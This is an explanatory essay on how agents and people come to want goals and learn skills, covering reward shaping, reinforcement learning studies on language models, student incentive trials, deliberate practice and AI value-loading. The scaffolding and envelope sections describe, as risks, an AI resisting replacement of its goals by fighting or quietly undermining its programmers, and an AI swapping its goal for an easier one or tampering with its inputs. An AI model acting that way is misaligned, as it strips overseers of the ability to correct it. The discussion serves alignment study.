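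They solved this by letting the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced so far, as well as on where it is now. The potential could be the furthest the car has ever got from the bottom, which doesn't drop when the car rolls back. They smoothed it slightly so that one lucky attempt wouldn't count for too much. With this reward, the car learned to reach the flag sooner and didn't avoid it.

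Lidayan and colleagues prove two results about potentials of this kind. The first applies to an agent that doesn't yet know what sort of world it is in and must choose between whole ways of learning. Extra rewards are guaranteed never to change which way of learning is best if and only if they take this form. The second applies to an ordinary agent learning one task. If the potential never falls and has an upper limit, it eventually has almost no room left to rise. From then on it can give any policy only a tiny advantage, so the policy that earns the most total reward is also very nearly the best at the real task.

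They illustrate the second result with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. If the potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, the agent tries more levers than it otherwise would. The extra reward for trying new levers runs out as it tries them, and the agent then settles on the rewarding lever. When the researchers instead rewarded variety in the last ten pulls, the agent kept leaving that lever to pull others.

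That last result is consistent with the worm experiments, where the bird needed a lasting taste for variety, because the worm moves and the lever doesn't. Singh and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, which is of little use to an agent that can't find or follow that policy. Given the bird's faulty world model, its best plan for getting worms was to go back to an empty corridor, and shaping would eventually have left that plan in place. Extra rewards that run out wouldn't have helped it for long either. A designer should use a reward that leaves the goal unchanged when they trust the agent to master the task eventually, but may have to permanently change what the agent wants when they know it never will.

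### Does reinforcement learning teach language models anything new?

Language models start with far better habits than an agent turning a lock at random, because a developer first trains a base model to predict text, and it picks up a good deal of mathematics and programming on the way. The developer may then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program scores each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, so this is a fairly pure case of rewarding the result.

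Many of these methods score each solution against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If two solutions out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right solutions get an advantage of about 1.73 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get −0.58 and become less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the reward, and that this happens most on the problems where it most needs a new method. As with the lock, the model has to find a right answer by chance before the reward can help, and it is more likely to do so if it already tends toward the right method.

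*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether RLVR lets a model solve problems it previously could not. It measures this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 also counts problems the model rarely solves, since a model with a 2% chance on each attempt has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256.

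In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. Over 450 training steps, pass@1 (the share of problems solved in a single attempt) rose from 9.9% to 42.5% on the training problems and from 10.2% to 28.3% on the new ones. Pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 67.2% to 64.3% on the training problems and from 69.1% to 63.9% on the new ones. Training made the model much more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve, but slightly reduced the number it could solve within 256 attempts. Most of the pass@1 gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps. After that, accuracy kept rising quickly on the training problems but barely moved on the new ones, which suggests that much of the later gain was specific to the problems the model had practised.

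The same pattern appeared with other models, and on programming problems and problems with pictures. On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition with 30 problems, one trained model solved 19 given enough attempts. The base model solved those 19 and four more. A model could reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working on some of the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked from one set.

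They conclude that current RLVR draws out abilities the base model already has. They contrast it with distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model. A distilled model did clearly better than its base model however many attempts the two were given, so it had apparently learned new methods from the stronger model.

This is strong evidence about where the solutions come from, but pass@256 is a generous measure of ability. Someone who gets a beam calculation right once in 256 attempts, and can't tell which attempt it was, isn't a competent engineer. If she practises until she gets it right every time, most people would say she has acquired a skill. Greater reliability can also let an agent complete tasks it almost always failed before. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a task of 100 steps about once in 38,000 attempts. If practice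 on shorter tasks raises that to 99%, it will complete the long one more than a third of the time, even though the training only strengthened an ability it already had.

Reinforcement learning can create skills outside language models. Yue and colleagues mention AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch by playing against itself. One side won every game, so there was always some success to learn from. A language model has vastly more possible outputs, nearly all of them nonsense. It needs its existing habits to find any right answers, but those habits also limit which answers it finds.

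### Longer training and a little teaching

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. If they are right, the declines in Yue's experiments may be partly due to the training method rather than a fixed limit on what reward can do.

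Cai and colleagues added a small amount of teaching to reinforcement learning. For each of five models, they graded each problem's difficulty by how many attempts the model needed. They chose ten problems the model could barely solve and ten just out of reach, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to these, and went back to ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Averaged over the five models and three sets of test problems, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5.

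The results behind that small average varied widely. Reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7% at 256 attempts, slightly higher than its score with the teaching. It lowered a Llama model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 73.6% to 55.4%. So ordinary RLVR can widen the range of problems a model can solve or narrow it badly. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so some of the variation is probably chance.

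The five base models failed on 538 test problems in total, counting a problem once for each model that failed on it. After the teaching and further training, they solved 226 of these. They also failed on some they had solved before, which left 350 unsolved. Twenty worked examples a round is very little teaching, and it seems to have helped by giving the models a first success that the reward could then strengthen. With the lock, this would be like showing the agent the first fifteen turns, which would leave it a one in 32 chance of guessing the rest.

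### When random rewards work

If reinforcement learning mainly draws out what a model can already do, the reward might not need to contain much information. In 2025 Shao and colleagues tested an extreme case by rewarding a model's answers at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. But Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

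One explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. When researchers showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, while a Llama model did so in 3.8%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the developers acknowledged possible contamination in their technical report. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with meaningless rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. If so, the extra 21.4 points came mostly from memory, and the experiment is poor evidence of hidden skill in mathematics.

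Shao and colleagues suspected that the gains came from clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of an output. They thought clipping might favour what the model already tends to do, which for this model included solving problems by writing code. Other researchers reply that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that stronger models gain because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping.

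Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the problem of memorised tests by generating new arithmetic problems. They compared two copies of the same OLMo-2 model. Its developers had saved the first at the end of the main training on mostly web text, and the second after some further training on carefully selected material. Both copies then trained on the same written answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the first copy had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the second gained 4.5. When the second had written them, the first gained 2.9 and the second 13.7. Because the answers and rewards were identical for both copies, the difference must come from what each had already learned.

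In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with random strings but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. After training with random rewards, one copy of the model rose from 20.5% accuracy to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from random strings, so the training must have brought out an ability it already had.

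However, the 68.5% comes from the best of 32 runs, and Mao and colleagues could identify that run only by marking its answers. A designer who keeps the best of many random runs is using the right answers to choose, even if none of the rewards depended on them. The average gains are much smaller, and they are a better guide to what random reward does by itself.

The comparison under correct rewards doesn't depend on the random rewards working. Two copies of OLMo each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before training, so a designer who tested them then would have seen no difference in their scores. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers. In their best runs, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

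## Do people acquire a skill because they want what it brings?

Chess and surgery are too recent for people to have evolved specific skills for them. People learn both anyway, usually because of something they want, such as winning, earning a living or curing patients. This suggests that motivation and a general ability to learn are enough to acquire a skill. If so, a designer could make the accountant want to build a bridge and expect her to learn engineering much as a medical student learns surgery.

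People can learn things that had little to do with their ancestors' lives. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) describes a college student who improved his score on a memory task by more than 1,000% through hundreds of hours of practice. Students in this research had only average results on tests of ability.

But surgeons are a biased sample, because it leaves out the many people who wanted to be surgeons and dropped out. Surgeons also learn from other surgeons, in hospitals that exist partly to train them, so their success doesn't show what they could have learned with only the desire to be surgeons.

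### What children learn before they need it

Someone who decides at 18 to become a surgeon can already read, count, handle a knife and ask for help, but she didn't learn these skills in order to become one. A toddler who keeps dropping a spoon from her high chair learns how things fall, but she does it because she enjoys it. Children also copy adults without knowing what the adults are trying to achieve.

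On this rival reading, people learn most of their skills through curiosity, play and imitation, before they have the goals those skills will serve. As adults, they apply those skills to their goals and add some specialised training. The simulated agent that practised opening boxes before there was food in them learned in a similar order.

If people learn skills mainly because they want what the skills bring, a designer could make a newborn want to build a bridge and wait for the child to learn how. But if early learning depends on play, a child who cared only about the bridge might never stack blocks or babble, because she couldn't know that either would help. The designer would then do better to leave the child's ordinary likings alone and add the desire to build a bridge later.

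Both readings are probably right, but for different ages. No one can raise a child to have only one goal to find out how much each contributes, but researchers have given schoolchildren and students a new reason to learn and measured the effect.

### Paying pupils

*Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) describes trials in 203 schools in Dallas, New York and Chicago, with roughly 27,000 pupils and $9.4 million in payments. Fryer, an economist, randomly chose which of the schools would pay their pupils for a year.

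In Dallas, second graders earned $2 for each book they read if they scored at least 80% on a short quiz about it, up to 20 books a semester. In New York, pupils took ten tests during the year. Fourth graders got $5 for finishing each one and $25 for a perfect score, and seventh graders got twice as much. In Chicago, ninth graders earned $50 for an A, $35 for a B and $20 for a C in each of five subjects every five weeks, with half the money held back until they graduated.

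Fryer then compared pupils in paying and non-paying schools on separate tests that earned them nothing:

| Pupils | Paid for | Average earned | Effect on reading | Effect on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, second grade | Reading books | $13.81 | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| New York, fourth grade | Test scores | $139.43 | −0.026 | 0.062 |
| New York, seventh grade | Test scores | $231.55 | 0.004 | −0.031 |
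| Chicago, ninth grade | Course grades | $695.61 | −0.006 | −0.010 |

The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the scores are. An effect of 0.1 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. None of the effects in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero. Fryer designed the trials to detect effects of 0.15 or more, so they could easily have missed a smaller one that was still worth the money.

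Payment did little to improve even the results it rewarded. Paid pupils in Chicago got slightly better grades and passed about half a course more than the comparison group, but both findings are borderline. In New York, paid seventh graders scored 0.115 standard deviations lower than unpaid ones on the last maths test that carried a payment.

The New York pupils did seem to want the money. When one school asked its pupils to propose a new school law, they voted almost unanimously to take the paid tests every day. Seven researchers followed twelve pupils and their families, and after each test they asked the pupils how they could earn more on the next one. The pupils all found this hard to answer. They talked about reading the questions more carefully or checking that they had entered their answers correctly, but nobody mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher about a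 confusing topic. One girl came close, saying "it sure would be nice to have a tutor or something."

Fryer suggests that these pupils didn't know how to turn effort into higher scores. Children in Dallas were paid for reading books, so they only needed to know how to read one. Dallas also had the only significant gain in the three cities, where pupils who took the usual English-language test improved by 0.173 standard deviations in reading. Pupils in bilingual classes, who took a Spanish test, did 0.118 standard deviations worse, although that could be chance. They had read an average of 6.4 books in English, and Fryer suspects that this interfered with their Spanish.

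He offers three other explanations for the difference between Dallas and the other cities. The pupils may have known what to do but been unable to make themselves work for a reward weeks away. They may have needed better teachers or more help at home. Or they may have thought that test scores were mostly luck. He tried to check whether teachers mattered by comparing New York pupils whose teachers had better and worse records. The result was inconclusive, because with better teachers, payment seemed to help more in fourth-grade maths but less in seventh-grade maths.

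The interviews make Fryer's first explanation plausible, but they involved only twelve pupils, and the cities differed in much besides what they paid for. He calls his discussion speculative. In a working paper with the same title, Fryer (2010) claimed more confidently that paying for inputs, such as reading, raises achievement and paying for results doesn't. In slides from the same month, he credited well-designed payments in Dallas and Washington, DC, with 2.2 to 3.1 extra months of schooling. The 2011 paper is a better guide, because in it he reports that the average effect in Dallas was close to zero and that only some pupils gained.

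### Why payment isn't the same as a new goal

Paying a pupil gives her another reason to get a good score, but it doesn't make her care about mathematics, and she still wants to see her friends and go to bed late. By contrast, the designer made the bridge the accountant's highest goal.

The reward for improving was also small. Fryer calculates that a New York fourth grader who raised her achievement by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a lot for one year, would have earned only $13.66 more. Most of the $139 that the average fourth grader received was for finishing the tests and doing about as well as she would have anyway. The payments stopped after a year, while a new final goal could last for life.

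Some psychologists think payment can make people enjoy an activity less, which would make payment a worse substitute for a new goal. Fryer found little sign of this in his surveys, but he notes that they are a weak test because the payments had so little effect on anything.

The trials therefore can't show what a child would do if she cared about mathematics more than anything else. She would probably keep trying things after a bad result, and might discover that homework helps. But the children in New York had ten tests to find a better method, and those the researchers interviewed still talked about checking their answers. Wanting something a bit more doesn't seem to be enough for a child who has no idea how to study.

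Results from elsewhere are mixed. Fryer describes a programme in Kenya that gave scholarships to sixth-grade girls who scored in the top 15% of their district. It paid for results, yet girls' scores rose by 0.19 standard deviations. Boys couldn't win anything, but their scores rose by 0.08, so the programme must have changed more than the girls' reasons to study. In Amsterdam, researchers offered first-year university students 227 or 681 euros to complete all their courses on time, and found only small and insignificant effects.

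### Money, help or both

If the New York pupils wanted to do better but didn't know how, offering them money and showing them how to study should help. Angrist, Lang and Oreopoulos (2009), in *Incentives and Services for College Achievement*, tested this combination on first-year students at a large Canadian university. They left out the quarter with the best school grades and randomly divided the other 1,656 into groups.

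One group of 250 could get help from trained older students, who answered questions and ran study groups on skills such as taking notes and preparing for exams. Another 250 could win up to $5,000, about a year's tuition, for reaching a target grade. A student with a weak school record needed a B average for the full sum, or a C+ for $1,000. A third group of 150 received both offers, and the remaining 1,006 received neither.

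In the autumn, women's grades rose by 2.6 points out of 100 when they were offered only the chance to win money, and by 4.2 when they were also offered help. By the end of the year, money alone no longer made a clear difference. But women with both offers had a grade average 0.24 points above the comparison group's 1.74 on a four-point scale, and they were 10 percentage points less likely to be on academic probation. Help alone had almost no effect on women's grades, so the combination achieved far more than the separate effects would suggest.

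The same women were still 0.28 points ahead in the second year, after both offers had ended. Angrist and colleagues conclude that the women had acquired better study habits, though not necessarily more knowledge of their subjects. The money had given them a reason to acquire these habits, which they seem to have kept after it stopped.

Money also led more students to use the help. About 43% of students offered both money and help contacted an adviser or went to a study group, compared with 26% of those offered help alone. Without help, students' desire for the money could fade. One student thought about the money constantly in the first semester, but then saw that their grades weren't improving and "just forgot about it".

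This is the best evidence here that wanting a result and being taught how to get it work better together, but it comes from fewer than 90 women at one university. None of the three offers clearly helped men. Men used the help less, and several earlier programmes had also worked better for women, but Angrist and colleagues say they have no simple explanation. The men presumably wanted the $5,000 too, so even offering money and help together is not always enough.

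### How much practice explains

A one-year trial can't show what someone might achieve by wanting something for fifteen years, but research on expert performance covers longer periods. In 1993 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues asked violinists to estimate how much they had practised at each age. By age 20, the best had averaged more than 10,000 hours, good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished group about 4,600. Ericsson argued that expert performance largely reflects such "deliberate practice". If he is right, anyone who wants a goal enough to put in the hours should become very competent at pursuing it.

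Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants to find out how closely hours of practice go with performance. The average correlation was 0.35. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in performance that practice statistically accounts for, which is about 12%. Macnamara and colleagues published a correction in 2018, and later papers on both sides of the argument use an overall figure of about 14%. As first published, the shares for each field were:

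- games: 26%
- music: 21%
- sports: 18%
- education: 4%
- professions: less than 1%

The figure for professions comes from only 321 people. Practice also explained more of the variation in performance on predictable tasks, such as running (24%), than on unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency (4%).

Practice can be necessary even when the figure is low. If every surgeon in a study had trained for exactly ten years, training would explain none of the differences between them, yet none of them could have operated without it. But the figures are evidence against the idea that hours of practice largely determine who becomes the best. They may also overstate the effect of practice, because people tend to give up things they do badly. A girl who wins her first few chess games is more likely to want to be a champion, and to practise, than one who loses them.

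Ericsson and Harwell replied that the meta-analysis by Macnamara and colleagues counted activities much looser than deliberate practice. By their definition, deliberate practice requires a qualified teacher who assesses the learner, sets a goal the learner can picture, and chooses an exercise that gives immediate feedback and allows repeated attempts. They cite the counting of nurses' hours in lectures and, in one study of athletes, hours spent watching the sport on television. National-team athletes in that study had spent less time watching than lower-level athletes, but eight times as long in individual coaching.

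Ericsson and Harwell excluded the studies that failed their criteria, including all those on education. Very few studies met the full definition, so they kept those in which people practised alone with a clear aim, even without regular lessons. In the remaining studies, practice explained 29% of the variation in performance, or 61% after a correction for unreliable measurements.

The original 29% is more convincing than the corrected 61%. The correction assumes that errors in people's memories hide a stronger link between practice and performance. But in the 2014 meta-analysis, practice explained 20% of the variation in performance when researchers interviewed people about their past, and only 5% when people or computers kept a log at the time. The correction would lead us to expect a stronger link in the studies that used logs, though those studies may have differed in other ways.

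The two sides still disagree about the definition of deliberate practice. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, a defence of the 2014 meta-analysis, discusses another group's finding of a correlation of 0.40 for practice they classed as deliberate and 0.21 for other kinds. It argues that the group didn't apply their own criteria consistently. In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, Ericsson maintains that his critics misunderstood his definition from the start.

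Ericsson's reply, though, gives a designer less reason to rely on motivation alone. Under his definition, teachers choose the exercises, so the better practice predicts performance, the more credit those teachers deserve. A violinist won't practise for 10,000 hours unless she wants to improve, but she also needs someone to tell her what to practise.

### Knowing how to practise

Ericsson and Harwell describe video recordings of children aged seven to nine practising music alone. The children didn't recognise their mistakes. They played through each piece a few times and hardly improved, much like the New York pupils who took test after test without thinking of homework. Ericsson and Harwell also cite a study in which more practice went with better playing only among children who said they wanted to master their instrument. A child who practises just to please her parents may therefore gain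 little from it, and one who is eager to play well may still need someone to point out her mistakes.

Adults can also practise for years without improving. Professional pianists aged 52 to 68 had spent nearly 58,000 hours practising alone, compared with about 18,000 for young experts, but they played no better. Much of their practice after music school was meant only to maintain their skill.

Some learners need little teaching. In one sample of chess players, those with coaches had higher ratings, but they also spent more time studying alone, and once that was accounted for, the amount of coaching made no difference. Chess players can learn a lot from books and databases, and they soon find out whether a move was bad. A bridge designer can use books too, but learning by trial and error on real bridges would be too dangerous.

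The accountant has a better chance than the children in these studies. She has passed professional exams, so she knows how to study, and she can find a college where engineers will correct her calculations. Her goal gives her a reason to enrol and keep going when the work is dull. If she didn't know how to study and had no teacher, wanting the bridge more might only make her repeat the same mistakes for longer.

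## Can an agent be made to value something it has no concept of?

A newborn has no concept of a bridge, so a designer who wants it to value one has nothing in its mind to refer to. If she waits until the child learns what a bridge is, it will already have other goals and may not welcome a new one. Babies learn by looking, reaching and crying for company, and they do these things because they already want something.

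In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the AI version of this the value-loading problem. A simple system may be unable to represent anything its programmers care about, while a very intelligent one may be able to stop them from changing its goals. A note in *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, discusses why the programmers couldn't leave the system switched off until it was clever enough to understand them. It would probably get the necessary concepts by dealing with the world, which it can't do while it is off.

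### What genes can't point to

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that genes face the same difficulty with brains. He starts with programmers who want an AI to value trees. They could write a utility function that looks up how many trees the AI believes there are. But the AI's concept of a tree will form during training, and the programmers can't know beforehand where in the network it will be or what form it will take. So they can't write the lookup before training starts.

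A child's concept of death, like a student's concept of fitness, probably doesn't form in a part of the brain that genes could specify. Turner infers that genes can't build a circuit that makes someone afraid when they think about death, and he says the same of circuits that respond to thoughts about family or status. But genes can build circuits that respond to the senses, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. A circuit that releases a reward when someone sees a cute face would be quite feasible.

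Turner argues that a circuit couldn't reliably find the concept of a person by checking a fixed position relative to the areas that process edges and shapes. He says people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so the circuit would miss their concept of a person. If they still care about other people, the circuit can't be what makes people care. He put the chance that genes can reach several such thoughts at under 4%, raised it to about 8% after talking to another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

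Some readers objected that evolution had built systems for hunger, fear and other bodily needs long before it built a large cortex. They argued that the newer parts of the brain learn to predict signals from these older systems, so learned concepts are tied to them from the start. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off bodily fear. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that this connection gives genes access to abstract concepts. One reader suggested sexual preferences, though these could also grow out of simple signals such as scent and body shape. Turner's argument gives a convincing reason why genes can't point directly at a learned concept, but a weaker reason to think they can't reliably produce a desire indirectly.

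### Crude signals that train the rest of the brain

Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes such a route in *Two subsystems*, part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. It starts with random connections, so its outputs are useless at first. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains innate circuits. Some of these produce behaviour directly, and others send rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

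Byrnes thinks this explains why animals process the same sights twice. A dark blob growing in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird diving at it. The mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise such blobs, but genes can't specify in advance which neurons will learn this, so they can't connect those neurons to the circuit for running away. The brainstem has its own, cruder visual system, which genes can connect directly to that circuit.

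The same division gives a baby its first motives. Byrnes thinks an agent that starts out knowing nothing needs innate curiosity, and perhaps an innate tendency to attend to certain things, or it might spend its life finding patterns in clouds. Evidence from newborns suggests that the human brainstem directs attention to faces and speech. An agent that already knows a lot, like Yudkowsky's pure fitness maximiser, may not need innate curiosity, but a newborn has not yet learned that information is useful.

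The steering part of the brain contains nothing that represents debt or soy sauce. According to Byrnes, a goal such as getting out of debt comes from a complicated interaction between innate rewards and learned concepts. One contributor to the discussion of *The heritability of human values* estimates that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. People have only about 25,000 genes but perhaps 100 trillion connections between brain cells.

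That essay uses behaviour genetics to criticise the idea that people learn their values from scratch. But genes could influence values without specifying them. If a gene made company slightly more rewarding, its carriers might grow up to care more about friendship, though the gene specified nothing about friends. Byrnes's account is still a broad theory of the brain, and many of its details are uncertain. It is also of limited help to someone who wants a precise result. Byrnes says AI developers might like to build in a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but adds that nobody knows how.

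### How a chick comes to want its mother

A newly hatched chick needs to stay near its mother, but its genes can't contain a picture of her. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, describes how the chick learns to recognise her through filial imprinting. During a sensitive period around hatching, it learns the features of an object just by being exposed to it, then seeks that object out.

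The object a chick imprints on is usually its mother because hens have the features that attract chicks. Chicks are drawn to red things, which resemble other chickens' heads, to things that move by themselves, and to face-like shapes, according to *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* (2024). *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object* (2022) reports that movement and sound attract them most strongly. In a farmyard, something that has a red head, makes noise and moves by itself is nearly always a hen.

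In laboratories, chicks have imprinted on plastic cylinders and computer displays, and 15 minutes of looking can be enough, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* (2021). Almost any conspicuous object will do in principle, so a chick that hatched beside a boot being pulled along on a string might well follow the boot. Innate preferences provide some protection, because chicks form stronger attachments to objects with features they already like.

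The chick's brain partly fits Byrnes's division. It stores the memory of the object in a forebrain region called the IMM, while its innate preferences involve other areas. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* (2019) found that in chicks hatched in the dark, one of these areas, part of the amygdala, responded to a social stimulus they had had no chance to learn about. But Byrnes puts the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) also links the IMM to a predisposition that needs no specific experience. So the line between innate and learned parts may be less clear than in Byrnes's outline.

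In the discussion of Turner's essay, one reader used imprinting in chicks to argue that genes can access learned concepts, because an innate circuit has to pick out the right object only roughly, and only until the learned concept takes over. Turner answered that imprinting relies on things the chick can see or hear, which he had never called inaccessible. He also couldn't think of a simple signal that would reliably pick out the thought "someone's cheating me".

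A designer could try the same method on the newborn by making it like long, level shapes held up at both ends. In most homes, the child would probably become attached to the kitchen table, which also fits that description. Raising it near many bridges would make it more likely to value bridges. The method depends on controlling what the child encounters early on, and it works better for visible things like bridges than for abstract ones like honesty.

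### A temporary goal

If a designer can't specify the final goal at the start, she could begin with a simpler one. Bostrom calls this motivational scaffolding. Programmers give an AI temporary goals that they know how to write in code. The AI pursues these while it develops richer concepts, and the programmers then replace them with the goals they wanted. In the same way, the designer could leave the newborn its ordinary liking for milk, play and company and install the bridge goal twenty years later.

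The AI may resist having its temporary goals replaced, because to the AI they are final goals and it has the usual reason to protect them. If it becomes powerful too early, it could make them permanent by fighting the programmers openly or quietly undermining their work. Bostrom suggests holding back its ability to plan and scheme while letting other abilities develop. This may be hard, since a system that understands what a promise is can probably also think about breaking one.

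The programmers could instead make the AI want to accept new goals from them, or even give it the sole goal of replacing its own goal. But they might still find a mature AI too complicated to alter. Bostrom considers making it want to develop a design they can understand. But wanting this wouldn't give the AI the engineering skill to do it, and Bostrom isn't sure that even a perfectly willing AI would be much better at it than its programmers.

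Temporary goals also affect which concepts the AI learns. A child who cares only about play may learn a lot about toy bridges and nothing about the load on a real one. When the designer installs the intended goal, the AI may still lack the concept she needs, or its version may be too vague.

### Wanting whatever is in the envelope

A designer can avoid replacing the goal by referring to it indirectly. Bostrom imagines writing down some values, sealing them in an envelope and giving an AI the goal of realising whatever the envelope describes. The AI can pursue this goal before it has any concept of what is inside, and the goal stays the same as the AI learns more.

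In Bostrom's formal version, the AI gives each possible action y the score

Σ P(w | E, y) × [Σ U(w) × P(U | w)]

where E is the AI's evidence, w is a possible world, U(w) is how good that world is according to the utility function U, and P(U | w) is the probability that U is the one in the envelope if w is the real world. The outer sum covers the possible worlds and the inner one the possible utility functions.

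Suppose the instructions in the envelope are to build either a bridge or a tunnel, success is worth 10, and the AI can build only one. If it thinks a bridge is 60% likely, building one without looking has an expected value of 6, and opening the envelope first raises that to 10. Opening the envelope is therefore worth 4, just as it would be worth 4 to learn which of two doors hid a prize given the same odds and stakes, so the AI has a reason to learn what it is supposed to want.

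This is probably as close as an agent can get to valuing something it has no concept of. But it still needs concepts of an envelope and a description, so the method wouldn't work on a newborn. The designer must also refer to the envelope's contents at a particular time, or the AI could replace the letter with one describing an easier goal. And the AI has to keep interpreting the letter correctly as its understanding of the world changes, which Bostrom regards as an open problem.

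### When the agent's picture of the world changes

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies what happens to an agent's goal when its ontology (its model of what the world contains) changes. Suppose an agent believes in classical physics and wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as the old model defined them. In that case, it can't tell which states of the room it wants. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

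He suggests translating the new model into the old one. For each state s′ in the new model, the translation φ gives the probability that it matches each old state s. The agent then values the new state by averaging the values of the old ones:

U′(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) × U(s)

To find φ, a program searches for translations in both directions between the old and new models, so that either can be used in place of the other. For example, if the agent translates its position from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of a step to the right, and translates the answer back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts. Both models should also predict nearly the same observations.

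De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs of the program was:

| Place in the new model | Match in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
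| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The old goal gave place 4 a value of 1 and the rest 0. The new one does the same for place 5, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. This works well partly because the agent can see the right end. If its goal had been to stand in the second place, the same translation would make the new second place worth 1 and the new third place worth about 0.5. The designer might have meant that, or might have cared only about the second place from the left.

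De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. But a designer usually wants to change something in the world, and such an agent might tamper with its inputs instead.

People seem to manage better. Most children who love dogs still love them after learning that dogs are made of cells. One participant in the discussion of Turner's essay suggested that learners have many overlapping models instead of one, and that their values spread across these models long before they study biology. If so, an agent that learns gradually may rarely face a sudden crisis. But people do sometimes go through something similar. Someone who has spent years trying to please a god and then stops believing in it may be unsure what to want next.

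### Pointing at the same thing

A designer's own concepts can also cause trouble. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that people's values are mostly about latent variables, which are things in a person's model of the world that they infer rather than observe directly, such as trees or a stranger's happiness. People also want these things to be real. Someone who hopes a missing friend is alive and happy wants more than to believe it, even if she will never find out.

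Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible futures. People rank a future low if its pictures show mass graves, but they miss a genocide that none of the pictures show. The AI might therefore learn to keep mass killings out of the news. To avoid this mistake, it has to pursue the things that people's concepts refer to, but some concepts refer to nothing. If a man wants ghosts to be happy, an AI that shares his model of the world will be wrong about ghosts, and an AI with a better model may find nothing that his wish refers to.

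The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, if anything, corresponds to the latent variables in someone's model. Wentworth thinks trees are a fairly promising case, because you can learn something about other trees by examining one. A learner with a very different mind would probably notice the same pattern. The same is probably true of bridges. It is less clear for bridges that are "worthy of the town", even if such a bridge is what the designer really wants.

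### Do language models avoid the difficulty?

Training a language model to predict huge amounts of text gives it many concepts, including kindness and honesty, before developers try to make it kind or honest. For many ordinary values, this solves the problem of the missing concept. Unlike the newborn's designer, developers can describe what they want in words, ask a model whether an answer is honest, and reward the answer accordingly.

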